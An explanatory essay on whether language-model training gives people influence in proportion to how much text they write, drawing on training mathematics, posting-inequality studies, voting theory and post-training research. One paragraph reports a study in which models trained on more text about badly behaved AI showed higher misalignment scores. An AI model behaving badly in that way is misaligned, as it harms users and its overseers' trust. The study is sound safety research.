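# Should people count in proportion to how much text they write? The arguments for and against

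## What does it mean to weight people by how much they write?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. It learns to do so from its training corpus, an enormous collection of writing by people. These people include internet commenters and bloggers, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Some write far more than others. One person might post every evening for fifteen years, while another leaves a single hotel review. The model learns from the text, not from a list of people, so the first person has thousands of times more influence on what it learns.

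*Volume weighting* means giving each person influence in proportion to how much text they have written. It follows from the arithmetic of the training method, even if nobody chose it as a principle.

### How prediction turns into a weighted average

The first stage of training repeats one exercise many times. The program takes a passage from the corpus, hides what comes after it, and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the context "The food was", after which a model could put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word the author actually wrote would have got a slightly higher probability.

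The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. If it gave that token 90%, the penalty is about 0.11. If it gave 10%, the penalty is about 2.3. The average penalty over the whole corpus is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model to minimize this loss.

The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. It is the sum of a fixed amount, which reflects how unpredictable the text is, and a measure of the mismatch between the probabilities and the frequencies, which is zero only when they agree exactly. If "delicious" follows "The food was" in 30% of cases, the best prediction is 30%, whatever the food was like.

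Those frequencies come from authors. Fix a context *c*, say the opening words of a sentence about a local road scheme. Let *p<sub>i</sub>*(*x*|*c*) be the probability that author *i* would continue with token *x*, and let *w<sub>i</sub>*(*c*) be author *i*'s share of all the tokens that people wrote in contexts like *c*. When nothing in the prompt identifies an author, the prediction with the lowest average loss is

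$$q(x\mid c)=\sum_i w_i(c)\,p_i(x\mid c)$$

The best prediction is a mixture of what each author would write, weighted by each author's share of the text. *Why think step by step?* (2023) gives a short proof for two sources, which extends easily to any number. The average loss in context *c* is the sum of each author's loss times that author's share. Regrouping the sum by token instead of by author turns it into the loss for a single imaginary author whose token frequencies are the weighted average of everyone's. The best prediction for one author is that author's own frequencies, so the best prediction here is the weighted average.

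In the formula, author *i*'s weight depends only on their share of the text, not on whether they are right, care about the matter, or have anything at stake in it.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as an imitation of a group rather than a person, and gives a mixture of the same form. In most of its experiments, each simulated expert supplies the same number of text samples, so the weights differ only because the experts favour different topics. In an ordinary corpus, authors also differ in how much text they supply.

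### Three writers

Suppose three people have written about a proposed bypass around their town. Ana has written 1,000,000 words, roughly the length of ten novels. Ben has written 10,000, and Chloe has written 100, which is one paragraph. Each would finish the sentence "The bypass would be a ..." with either "mistake" or "blessing".

| Writer | Words written | Share of the text | Chance of writing "mistake" |
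|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,000,000 | 99.0% | 90% |
| Ben | 10,000 | 0.99% | 20% |
| Chloe | 100 | 0.01% | 10% |

The mixture gives "mistake" a probability of 0.990 × 0.9 + 0.0099 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 0.1, or about 89%. Almost all of that comes from Ana. If Chloe had never written her paragraph, the figure would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. If each person had a weight of one third, "mistake" would get 40%, and "blessing", which two of the three favour, would be more likely.

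If a model gave the 40% answer, further training would soon move it back towards Ana, because its average penalty for that word on this corpus would be about 0.87, against 0.34 for the volume-weighted answer. The training objective therefore favours weighting people by how much they write over counting them equally.

The gap can widen again when the model produces text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the output favours the likeliest token. Near zero, the model picks that token every time, so Ana's 89% becomes 100%. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that low-temperature output amounts to a majority vote among the people who produced the training data. The proof assumes that everyone has equal weight. With the unequal weights here, Ana has 99 of every 100 votes.

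They also tested the idea on chess by training models on human games from lichess.org, leaving out games by players above a set rating. The model trained only on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 when they set the temperature close to zero. Pooling many weak players had cancelled out many of their individual blunders. This is decent evidence that trained networks pool their sources, as the formula predicts. But chess players all accept the same standard for what makes a move better or worse, and people may not share such a standard for a bypass. If Ana and Ben disagree because they want different things for the town, there is no error for the averaging to remove.

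All of this applies to the model's default output, when the prompt does not ask for any particular person's or group's view. A prompt can shift the weights. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, author *i*'s weight in context *c* is proportional to the number of words they wrote multiplied by how often *c* appears in their writing. Suppose the prompt begins "Speaking as a bus driver", a phrase that Chloe used once in her 100 words, Ana once in her million, and Ben never. Ana and Chloe now have equal weight, and the probability of "mistake" falls to 50%. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the same kind of shifting mixture for topics instead of authors, in which every further word in the context multiplies the weight of the topics that make it likely. Context can therefore override the initial weights set by volume, but it has to be 10,000 times more typical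 of Chloe than of Ana just to give them equal weight.

Even that overstates Chloe's chances, because the formula describes the best possible predictor. *A Mathematical Exploration* says that real training cannot reach this ideal, because data, model size and the training procedure all impose limits. A model can learn Ana's habits from her million words but can hardly learn Chloe's from 100, so a prompt that points to Chloe may get a guess about people who sound like her.

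### How unequal is real output?

Some people write far more than others. Pew Research Center (2019) linked survey answers to Twitter (now X) accounts and found that, among US users, the most active 10% wrote 80% of all tweets. The average member of that group therefore wrote about 36 times as many tweets as the average user outside it. In the summer of 2021, the top quarter wrote 97% of tweets, according to Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*. The median member of that quarter tweeted 65 times a month, while the median user in the other three quarters did not tweet.

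However, the 97% overstates how much of the text came from the top quarter, because 49% of the group's posts in 2021 were retweets. A retweet repeats someone else's words and so adds to the volume of the person copied. Another 33% of the posts were replies, and only 14% were original tweets.

Comments are a cleaner measure, since people mostly write their own. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, counted every comment on the discussion site Reddit for each month of 2021, with around ten million commenters a month. The most active fifth wrote 84% of the comments, and about half of the commenters wrote exactly one. Larger forums were more unequal than small ones, though the rise levelled off among the very largest. Simulations ruled out the possibility that big forums were more unequal simply because they were more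 likely to contain a few extremely active users.

Writing on Wikipedia appears to be even more concentrated. Purdue University's *Wikipedia's 1%* (2017) reports that Sorin Matei and Brian Britt had data on every edit from the site's first ten years, 2001 to 2010. Matei says that the top 1% of editors created about 80% of the content, though the exact number must depend on how one credits an editor who reworks another's paragraph. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that on Community Notes, where X users write corrections to misleading posts, the top 1% of authors wrote 28% of the notes and the top 10% wrote 58%.

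The least extreme of the headline figures comes from South Korea. For *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2026) collected 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, the country's largest news aggregator, from 2008 to 2020. On average, the top 10% of commenters wrote 50% of the comments and the bottom 40% wrote 15%.

That average probably understates how much of a training corpus would come from the most active writers, because a corpus combines many years of text and the same people tend to remain the most active. Of the users in Naver's top tenth in a given month, 64% were still there the next month. Kim and Noh's sample sizes are further evidence. They ranked users by their comments over the whole dataset and drew 1% of the comments from each group, about 1.34 million from the top 1% of users and about 29,000 from the bottom 40%. If those samples scale up as described,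 the top 1% wrote roughly half of all the comments over the thirteen years, and the bottom 40% wrote about 1%.

Short windows may hide inequality on other platforms too. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) divided data from X, YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, into five-day slices. Within a slice, posting was often less skewed than the likes and replies that posts attracted. They suggest this may be because a few days is too short for extreme posters to get far ahead of other users, though they did not test this against longer slices. Even so, the number of posts per user was nearly always closer to a power law, in which a few very large values make up much of the total, than to a thin-tailed distribution, in which such values are very rare. Inequality within each platform stayed broadly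 stable over the years.

These counts of comments and notes also leave out the people who wrote none. In the earlier preprint of the Naver study, *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), Kim and Noh say their inequality figures are probably a lower bound for this reason. They cite the "90-9-1" rule of thumb, which says that 90% of users read without contributing, though in the published version they add that nobody has tested the rule rigorously. Volume weighting gives silent readers a weight of zero, so a fourth resident who lives beside the planned bypass but has never posted about it does not appear in the mixture.

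None of these studies measured authorship inside a training corpus. They count posts rather than words, and they cover social platforms, whereas books and newspapers have their own inequalities tied to professional writing. Still, combining these sources is unlikely to give people anything close to equal shares of the text.

Real weights only approximate raw volume, because developers filter text, remove duplicates and repeat some sources more than others. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) describes a way to tune the weights. It estimates how a model trained on a blend of sources would perform by taking a weighted average of the predictions of models trained on one source each, and the developer can vary each source's weight. Within a source, though, a person who wrote more still counts for more unless someone prevents it.

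Some evidence suggests that the make-up of a corpus carries through to a model's output on contested questions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the corpora behind three open models and classified whether each one supported or opposed positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They then put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to the models. Across the eight issues, the balance of support and opposition in the documents correlated at 0.88 with the balance in the models' answers. Eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation does not establish that the documents caused the answers. Because the study counted documents rather than authors, it also cannot distinguish a view that a thousand people hold from one that a single person posted a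 thousand times, and neither can the mixture formula.

Defenders of volume weighting can argue that people who write more tend to know more, have put in more effort, or care more about the outcome. If volume shows how much people care, Ana's million words resemble a pile of votes under cumulative voting, where each voter has the same number of votes and may put several on one option, or under quadratic voting, where voters buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number bought. Opponents can object that volume weighting rewards literacy, leisure, a good internet connection and compulsive posting, and that it violates the principle of equal say, which holds that each person's judgement should have the same influence on a common decision. Other rules would give Ana less than 99% of the influence but more than a third. Under concave weighting, for instance, more text brings more influence,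 but each further word adds less than the one before.

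## Is a share of the training corpus a kind of vote?

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about AI for many years, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "by writing, you are voting on the future of the Shoggoth" (a nickname for large language models, taken from a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction). The votes are the tokens that a model has to predict. He argues that people who write nothing give up their say, and that a value nobody has expressed online does not exist for the AI.

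The economist Tyler Cowen makes a milder claim. In a Bloomberg column quoted in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, he wrote that he had begun to think of himself as writing for AI as well as about it. One of his reasons is to have more influence on the world. But influence is different from a vote, since a newspaper can influence an election without casting a ballot. Calling a share of the corpus a vote implies that there is a count and that each person's text is included in it.

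There is a count, and it works like a voting rule called random ballot, in which every ballot goes into a hat and one is drawn to decide the outcome. If a model picks each token at random according to the probabilities in the mixture formula, the result is the same as drawing one token at random from everything people wrote in similar contexts, then letting its author continue. Ana, who wrote a million words about the bypass, has 99 of every 100 ballots in the hat.

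Under random ballot, every extra ballot shifts the odds a little, whereas in an ordinary election one more ballot changes nothing unless the result is very close. Likewise, even Chloe's hundred words have a slight effect. The American Scholar compares writing for AI to voting in an election, which people do without expecting much effect because it matters morally to express their wishes.

Much else that people expect of a vote is missing. Nobody set a question, and most of the writers did not know they were voting. Nobody decided who could take part either, so governments are counted alongside people. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in some languages, with the highest share in Uyghur.

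Some developers discount such text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian-language data especially strictly. One reason was a network of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda, which a French government agency exposed in 2024. Another was that Russian law effectively criminalizes dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights, so Russian text on that subject mostly reflects one permitted view. These developers are acting rather like election officials who throw out ballots cast under duress, but they also write the rules for which ballots count.

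### Alexander's dilemma

Scott Alexander doubts that one writer can achieve much this way. In *Writing For The AIs*, a November 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he imagined writing a good argument for atheism and asked whether it would make future AIs more likely to be atheists. If a model takes a weighted average of all the text on religion, his essay would barely count against thousands of years of writing, and only the few people who publish 5,000 novels on the theme would make a difference. If the model reasons through the question itself, a superintelligent one could think far beyond anything in the essay. Anyone who hopes to persuade AIs by writing well needs a theory of how they form beliefs that avoids both outcomes.

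At 100,000 words each and about six bytes a word, 5,000 novels take up 3 gigabytes. The main corpus behind OLMo 2, one of the open models that Ceron and colleagues studied, is 22.4 terabytes, so the novels would be about 0.013% of it. They would have very little weight on a subject as widely covered as religion. But an author's weight depends on the context, and on a subject that otherwise fills only one ten-thousandth of the corpus, the novels would outweigh everything else. The averaging half of the dilemma is therefore much worse for an essay on atheism than for one on a bypass.

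Gwern suspects that novels are a poor choice anyway. In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, he argues that models learn to keep fiction separate from other contexts. Models trained on text about Harry Potter never advise someone who is late for work to travel by the Floo Network, the books' system of magical fireplaces. He did not test this strong suspicion with an experiment, but it fits the mixture formula, in which text from one kind of context has little weight in another.

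His other advice seems to contradict the idea that volume is what counts. He tells writers to avoid politics and current news, which everyone else covers, and to record what nobody has written down. His ideal text is an account of building a fence on a farm, written in an African language that hardly appears online.

Both ideas follow from the same training rule. Suppose the model currently gives probability *q* to "mistake" as the word for the bypass. Each "mistake" in the text pushes *q* up with a force proportional to 1 − *q*, and each "blessing" pushes it down with a force proportional to *q*. When *q* is 89%, one "blessing" is more surprising than one "mistake" and pushes about eight times as hard. But there are about eight times as many "mistakes", so the forces cancel and *q* stays at 89%. A surprising sentence has more effect than a predictable one, but quantity still determines the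 probability the model learns.

A good essay can also have an effect even if models only average. Goedecke points out in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans* that models read far more discussion of well-known posts than the posts themselves. His example is "glue work", a term Tanya Reilly popularized for the under-rewarded coordination that holds teams together. GPT-5 uses the term immediately when someone asks about coordination work. Reilly did not have to write millions of words, because other people found the idea useful and repeated it. So an author's own word count can be a bad measure of their influence, and human readers still help select which ideas get repeated. Even so, Goedecke's first piece of advice is to write more.

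Alexander imagines an AI that settles some moral questions by holding an election among all humans, living and dead, and asks whether a writing career would really be a better way to vote than a short list of moral opinions. If the aim is to find out what someone wants, the list may be enough. Ana's first thousand words probably make her opposition to the bypass clear. Unless the other 999,000 contain new reasons or facts, they add to her weight without making her view any clearer.

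### Does volume move only the default?

A prompt can shift the weight each side gets, so a user who wants the case for the bypass can ask for it. On this view a corpus is more like a library than a ballot box, because a reader can still borrow one book even if the library has a thousand copies of another.

This is right about what a model can produce, and it limits the voting claim. But unlike a library, a chatbot answers questions. Someone who asks whether the bypass is a good idea, without mentioning bus drivers or shopkeepers, gets the default answer and may not know there was another view to ask for. The default can also enter through vocabulary. A manager who asks GPT-5 about coordination work gets the term "glue work", and with it the idea that such work is under-rewarded.

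Defaults matter more as more people rely on them. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that around 13% of eligible UK voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choice. They also cite Röttger and colleagues, who found that models used as writing assistants kept consistent biases on some issues even when prompts asked for different perspectives. Asking for another view is therefore only a partial remedy, and it works worst for people like Chloe, who left little text for the model to learn from.

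### Does later training override the corpus?

After a model has learned to predict text, companies put it through post-training before release, shaping its behaviour with chosen examples, ratings or written principles. Alexander expects companies to train their models to be neutral on sensitive subjects such as religion, rather than leave those subjects to the corpus. Goedecke agrees that if writers could shape what models believe, the companies would probably take over the process. If they are right, a share of the corpus is only an advisory vote, and the company makes the final decision.

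The mathematics of one common method suggests that the corpus keeps some influence. In this method, a reward model (a separate model that scores answers) guides the changes. In the standard theory, which real training only approximates, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here *π*<sub>base</sub> is the probability that the original model gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, *β* sets how strongly the reward counts, and *Z<sub>x</sub>* makes the probabilities add up to one. Post-training multiplies the original odds. The corpus made "mistake" about eight times as likely as "blessing". If the reward doubles the relative odds of "blessing", "mistake" falls from 89% to 80%. To make the two words equally likely, the reward would have to multiply those odds by about eight. If the reward model scores both words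 equally, because nobody thought about bypasses when collecting the ratings, the odds stay at about eight to one.

The scores may also carry traces of earlier training, because developers usually build reward models from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead.

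Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. The ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma group included, on average, five relationship words and no achievement words, compared with 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words for the Llama group. The Llama and Gemma models showed the same split before any post-training.

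Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using the same settings and human preferences. The gap narrowed as they added data, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to bring the two models close together. When they started from a third model family, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000 pairs. The gap was also striking between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, though that team's method was designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

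These experiments varied the starting model and the preference data, but did not vary the pretraining text on its own. The study is good evidence that post-training does not completely erase what a model learned in pretraining. But because Llama and Gemma differ in much besides their corpora, it cannot establish that the share of text on each side determined what they learned.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how far post-training can push a model's opinions. They took survey questions on which two groups gave different majority answers, such as 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans. They built eleven sets of training examples, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and used them to train three open models that had had no post-training. They compared five sequences of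 training methods, all starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

Depending on the mixture of examples used in post-training, versions of one model sided with the Democratic majority on anywhere from 0% to 99% of the questions where the model matched either party. A company can apparently get nearly any answer it likes by training a model directly on the question. On questions that the examples did not cover, the answers moved in the same direction, but less far.

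Volume also mattered within the post-training data. On the questions that data covered, a group that supplied a majority of the examples got an even larger majority of the models' answers. Post-training therefore moves part of the weighting problem to a smaller set of text, where the developer chooses who counts, rather than removing it.

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo these leanings. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought a model back to the middle, however far it had leaned. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, left it close to where it started when the data were balanced, and needed a clear majority of opposing examples to correct an extreme lean. With some sequences that included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own sampled answers, no mixture of data could restore balance from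 some starting points. But all these leanings came from an earlier round of post-training, so the experiment does not test whether post-training can remove a leaning that came from the corpus.

One result is some evidence against Alexander's second possibility, that models will think for themselves. When the models wrote out reasoning before answering, they no longer exaggerated the imbalance in the data, but their answers still followed it closely. A group with 70% of the examples got roughly 70% of the answers. The test was limited because the models were small, answered multiple-choice questions, and had learned from reasoning written by another AI.

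Two studies compare finished models with their corpora. In one, by Ceron and colleagues, OLMo 2 was the only model with available versions from each stage of training. It leaned in much the same political direction before and after post-training, though the original version answered less consistently. The correlation between documents and answers was 0.88 for the original model and its main corpus, and 0.93 for a later version and its preference data. Political documents were much rarer in the post-training data than in the corpus, so the post-training data is less likely to have created the leaning. But those documents leaned the same way, so the study cannot show whether post-training reinforced the leaning or left it unchanged.

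The size of the imbalance is less certain than its direction. Ceron and colleagues counted between 2.3 and 12 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. When they tested their classifier on news articles, it wrongly labelled 14.1% of neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning. Since most documents in a corpus are neutral, errors in that proportion could alone produce much of the ratio of about 2.5 they found in the main corpora. A separate check, based on which news outlets the documents came from, showed a milder left lean, with the left making up 59% to 65% of the weighted total.

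Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, come closest to comparing surveys, which count each respondent once, with corpora, which count text. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For each case, at least 1,500 people had said whether they agreed with the Court. They asked eight finished models each of the same questions 30 times. They also searched five corpora for documents about each case and had a language model rate how far each document supported the ruling.

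Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the survey answers. The researchers could pair only two, both OLMo models, with their exact training corpus. These two had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with the corpus, and on these questions both resembled it significantly more than they resembled any group of people surveyed.

This is suggestive, but a correlation of about 0.6 accounts for only 30% to 40% of the variation between cases, and not every model fit the pattern. A large Llama model matched Democratic respondents about as well as it matched its corpus, the model T0 matched only the general public, and BLOOMZ did not match its listed corpora at all. GPT-4o matched several of these public corpora even though OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, perhaps because all large web corpora are alike or because the models and the documents share some other influence.

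To test whether the amount of text causes the leaning, a study has to change the corpus itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that contained different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. The models behaved worse when trained on more text about badly behaved AI, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores, a measure of bad behaviour, from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

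This is the best evidence here that the quantity of text alone can affect a finished model, though it concerns how AI systems behave rather than people's views on abortion or bypasses. The added documents were synthetic, so no real author gained or lost a share. Companies can override the corpus's influence on the questions they choose to train on. On other questions, some of that influence probably survives, and how much may depend on the training method. Most of the models in these studies were small, and the most advanced models of 2026 may behave differently.

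### Is a repeated reason still one reason?

Perhaps text should not be treated as votes at all. People write to give reasons, and repeating a reason does not make it better. Suppose Ana's million words contain five separate arguments against the bypass, and Chloe's paragraph contains one fact that nobody else mentions: the new road would cut the only bus route to the hospital. Chloe's paragraph might decide the matter if reasons are weighed, even though she would have only 0.01% of the influence by word count.

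US federal agencies are meant to weigh public comments on proposed regulations by their content rather than their number. Before an agency issues most kinds of regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires it to publish a proposal, let the public send in written data, views or arguments, and consider what is relevant in them. Anyone may comment, as often and at whatever length they like. But according to *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process*, from the Office of the Federal Register, the process is not like a ballot, and an agency may not base a final rule on how many comments were for or against it. The government's Regulations.gov website advises commenters that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters.

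Counting the public comments on net neutrality in 2017 would mostly have measured who had the better software. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's report *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced more than 8.5 million of them in the names of real people. A 19-year-old college student who opposed the repeal used software to submit 7.7 million under invented names.

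Language models make such campaigns even easier. In 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area considered rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. The regulator's board rejected the rules. It is hard to know whether the comments changed the outcome, but officials may notice how many comments they receive even when they are not supposed to count them.

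People who think of text as reasons can fairly say that a corpus should work like a rulemaking record, where agency staff group identical letters together and answer the significant points. The first stage of training, the prediction exercise, has no such step. A developer can delete duplicates, and Gwern warns that even long quotations may cause a filter to discard an essay. But these filters look for repeated strings of words, so if Ana makes the same point in a thousand different ways, all thousand versions can remain, and each one pushes the model's probabilities towards her view.

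Repetition can also be informative. If a thousand residents each write that the bypass would keep them awake at night, they give one reason, but it applies to a thousand people. The number of people a decision affects is relevant to whether it is a good one. An agency can account for this by estimating how many homes are near the road, including those of people who never wrote in. Weighting by volume cannot distinguish the thousand residents from one person who writes a thousand complaints.

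Models that check facts and weigh arguments may eventually treat text more as an agency does. Until then, the arguments about whether prolific writers deserve more weight matter to the extent that the volume of text still affects a model's default answers. Volume may have little effect on answers about religion, if Alexander is right that companies will train their models to be neutral. It is likely to have much more effect on answers about a bypass that no AI developer has heard of. A user who asks about the bypass without naming a point of view will probably get an answer close to Ana's.

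## Do people who write more know more?

A model could reasonably answer like Ana if she knew the most about the bypass. She might be a traffic engineer who has written about roads for twenty years, while Chloe wrote her paragraph after glancing at a poster. People who know a subject well have more to write about it, and people who write about it for years tend to learn more about it. If volume is a rough measure of knowledge, volume weighting gives the most influence to the people who will use it best.

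### Mill's extra votes

The classic argument for giving knowledgeable people more say comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he defended plural voting, under which nearly every adult would have a vote but some would have several. Suppose two people disagree about some business that concerns them both. One of them has to give way, at least in part, and Mill thought it worse if the person with better judgement did so. If the business concerned only one of them, that person could decide alone, however foolishly. But a government's decisions affect everyone, so each voter has power over other people. In the pamphlet *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), Mill denied that anyone has a right to power over others.

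On the pamphlet's scale, an unskilled labourer would have one vote, a skilled labourer two, a foreman perhaps three, and a farmer, manufacturer or trader three or four. Lawyers, doctors, clergymen, artists and "a literary man" would have five or six. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that Mill wanted plural voting to last indefinitely, though many later readers took it for a temporary measure to ease the arrival of universal suffrage. Mill's own words support the paper's reading, since he called equal voting "in principle wrong".

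Mill opposed giving extra votes for property, except as a stopgap. He granted that richer people were better educated on average, so wealth was some evidence of knowledge. But he thought luck did more than merit to make people rich, and that nobody could be sure of rising in the world by learning more. He preferred tests such as examinations that anyone could sit, however poor, or a few years of success, not just employment, in a demanding occupation.

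The same reasoning counts against volume. Even if prolific writers know more on average, a person can write a million words without anyone checking any of them. A defender can reply that Mill would have kept the double votes that some property owners already had until someone devised a better test, and that nobody has set an examination for people who write online.

Volume weighting also has an advantage over Mill's scheme, because a person's weight varies by subject. Mill's lawyer would have five or six votes on every issue. In the mixture formula, a hydrologist who writes about groundwater has a lot of weight on groundwater and hardly any on divorce law. If people mostly write about what they know, most of the weight on each subject goes to people who know about it.

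However, Mill held that people with extra votes must never be able to outvote the rest of the community, because they might then pass laws to suit themselves. Volume weighting can easily break this limit. On Reddit, it would let the most active fifth of commenters outweigh everyone else. Mill's scale also runs only from one vote to about six, whereas Ana has 10,000 times as much text as Chloe.

### When silence helps

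If people who knew little chose to write less, weighting people by how much they write would favor the knowledgeable without anyone having to test them. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) showed that voters who know little can have good reason to abstain, even when voting takes no effort or money.

In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. Everyone wants the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it is expensive. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The others think there is a 90% chance that the alternative is expensive. It seems obvious that the uninformed voters should choose the status quo.

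But suppose all the uninformed voters choose the status quo. If the alternative is expensive, the informed voters choose the status quo too, so the result is unanimous and one vote makes no difference. An uninformed vote can change the result only if someone has voted for the alternative, which happens only when the alternative is cheap and a vote for the status quo is therefore wrong. If all the uninformed voters switch to the alternative, each has a reason to switch back. They do best to abstain and leave the decision to the informed voters.

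Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove more generally that an uninformed voter who shares the informed voters' aims and is indifferent between voting one way and the other does strictly better by abstaining. When voters behave strategically, large elections almost always produce the winner that a fully informed electorate would choose. *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory* reports that people in an experiment acted as if they understood the problem. They adjusted less than the theory recommends, but turnout and margins of victory came close to its predictions.

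The case for silence is even simpler when a model picks its answer at random, with each answer's probability proportional to the amount of text supporting it. The chance of a right answer is then the average of the writers' chances of being right, weighted by how much each wrote, so anyone whose judgement is worse than that average improves the result by writing nothing. The many people who read forums without posting may be sensibly leaving the matter to others.

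That only works if people want the same thing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model also includes partisans, who prefer one candidate whatever the facts and always vote, informed or not. If Ana hates all new roads, she has no reason to stop writing when she runs out of things she knows. The model's voters also know whether they are informed, whereas someone who is confident but mistaken about traffic will not think of abstaining.

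There is some evidence that more educated people are more likely to take part. Feddersen and Pesendorfer cite an analysis of 1972 US census data, which predicted that each extra four years of schooling would raise a person's likelihood of voting by 4 to 13 percentage points. But each voter in that election had one vote. The theory can explain why Chloe might leave the decision about the bypass to Ana and Ben, but not why Ana should have 100 times as much influence as Ben if both of them are informed.

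### How much extra weight could expertise justify?

For one kind of question, there is an exact answer. Suppose several people judge a yes-or-no question. It has a right answer, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and everyone wants to get it right. Person *i* is right with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and one person's errors are independent of another's. The method most likely to reach the right answer is a weighted majority vote in which person *i* has the weight

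$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman explored its implications in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984).

The logarithm comes from the ordinary rule for updating on evidence. Someone who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to answer "yes" when "yes" is correct as when it is wrong, so their "yes" multiplies the odds by 9. A "no" from someone who is right 60% of the time divides the odds by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the answers can be counted like votes.

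| Chance of being right | Odds of being right | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

A person who is right 99% of the time therefore deserves about 11 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. Twelve of the less accurate people should outvote the more accurate one if they all agree. The ratio exceeds 100 only when the less accurate person is close to guessing, such as being right 51% of the time. Someone who is right less than 50% of the time gets a negative weight, because their answer is evidence for the opposite one. The amount a person writes can't be negative, so weighting by volume gives someone who is usually wrong more influence the more they write.

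These ratios are far smaller than the ratios of text in the three-writer example. If Ben is right 60% of the time, Ana would have to make only about one mistake in 400 quadrillion answers to deserve 100 times his weight. If Ana is right 99% of the time, Chloe deserves one ten-thousandth of her weight only if Chloe is right about 50.01% of the time.

Even a much more generous assumption does not justify proportional weights. Suppose someone with ten times the text had ten times the odds of being right. If Chloe's odds are 1.5 to 1, Ben's are 150 to 1 and Ana's are 15,000 to 1. Hardly anyone is that reliable about anything, yet the best weights come to 0.41 for Chloe, 5.0 for Ben and 9.6 for Ana. Ana has 64% of the total, compared with 99% under proportional weights, and two people like Ben could outvote her. The weighting is still concave because the best weight rises only with the logarithm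 of the odds.

Shapley and Grofman give an example of what a group gains by weighting its members well. Two of the five members are right 90% of the time, and the other three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than relying on one of the best members alone. With suitable weights, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The group is then right 92.7% of the time, so the weaker members make it more accurate than either of the best members alone.

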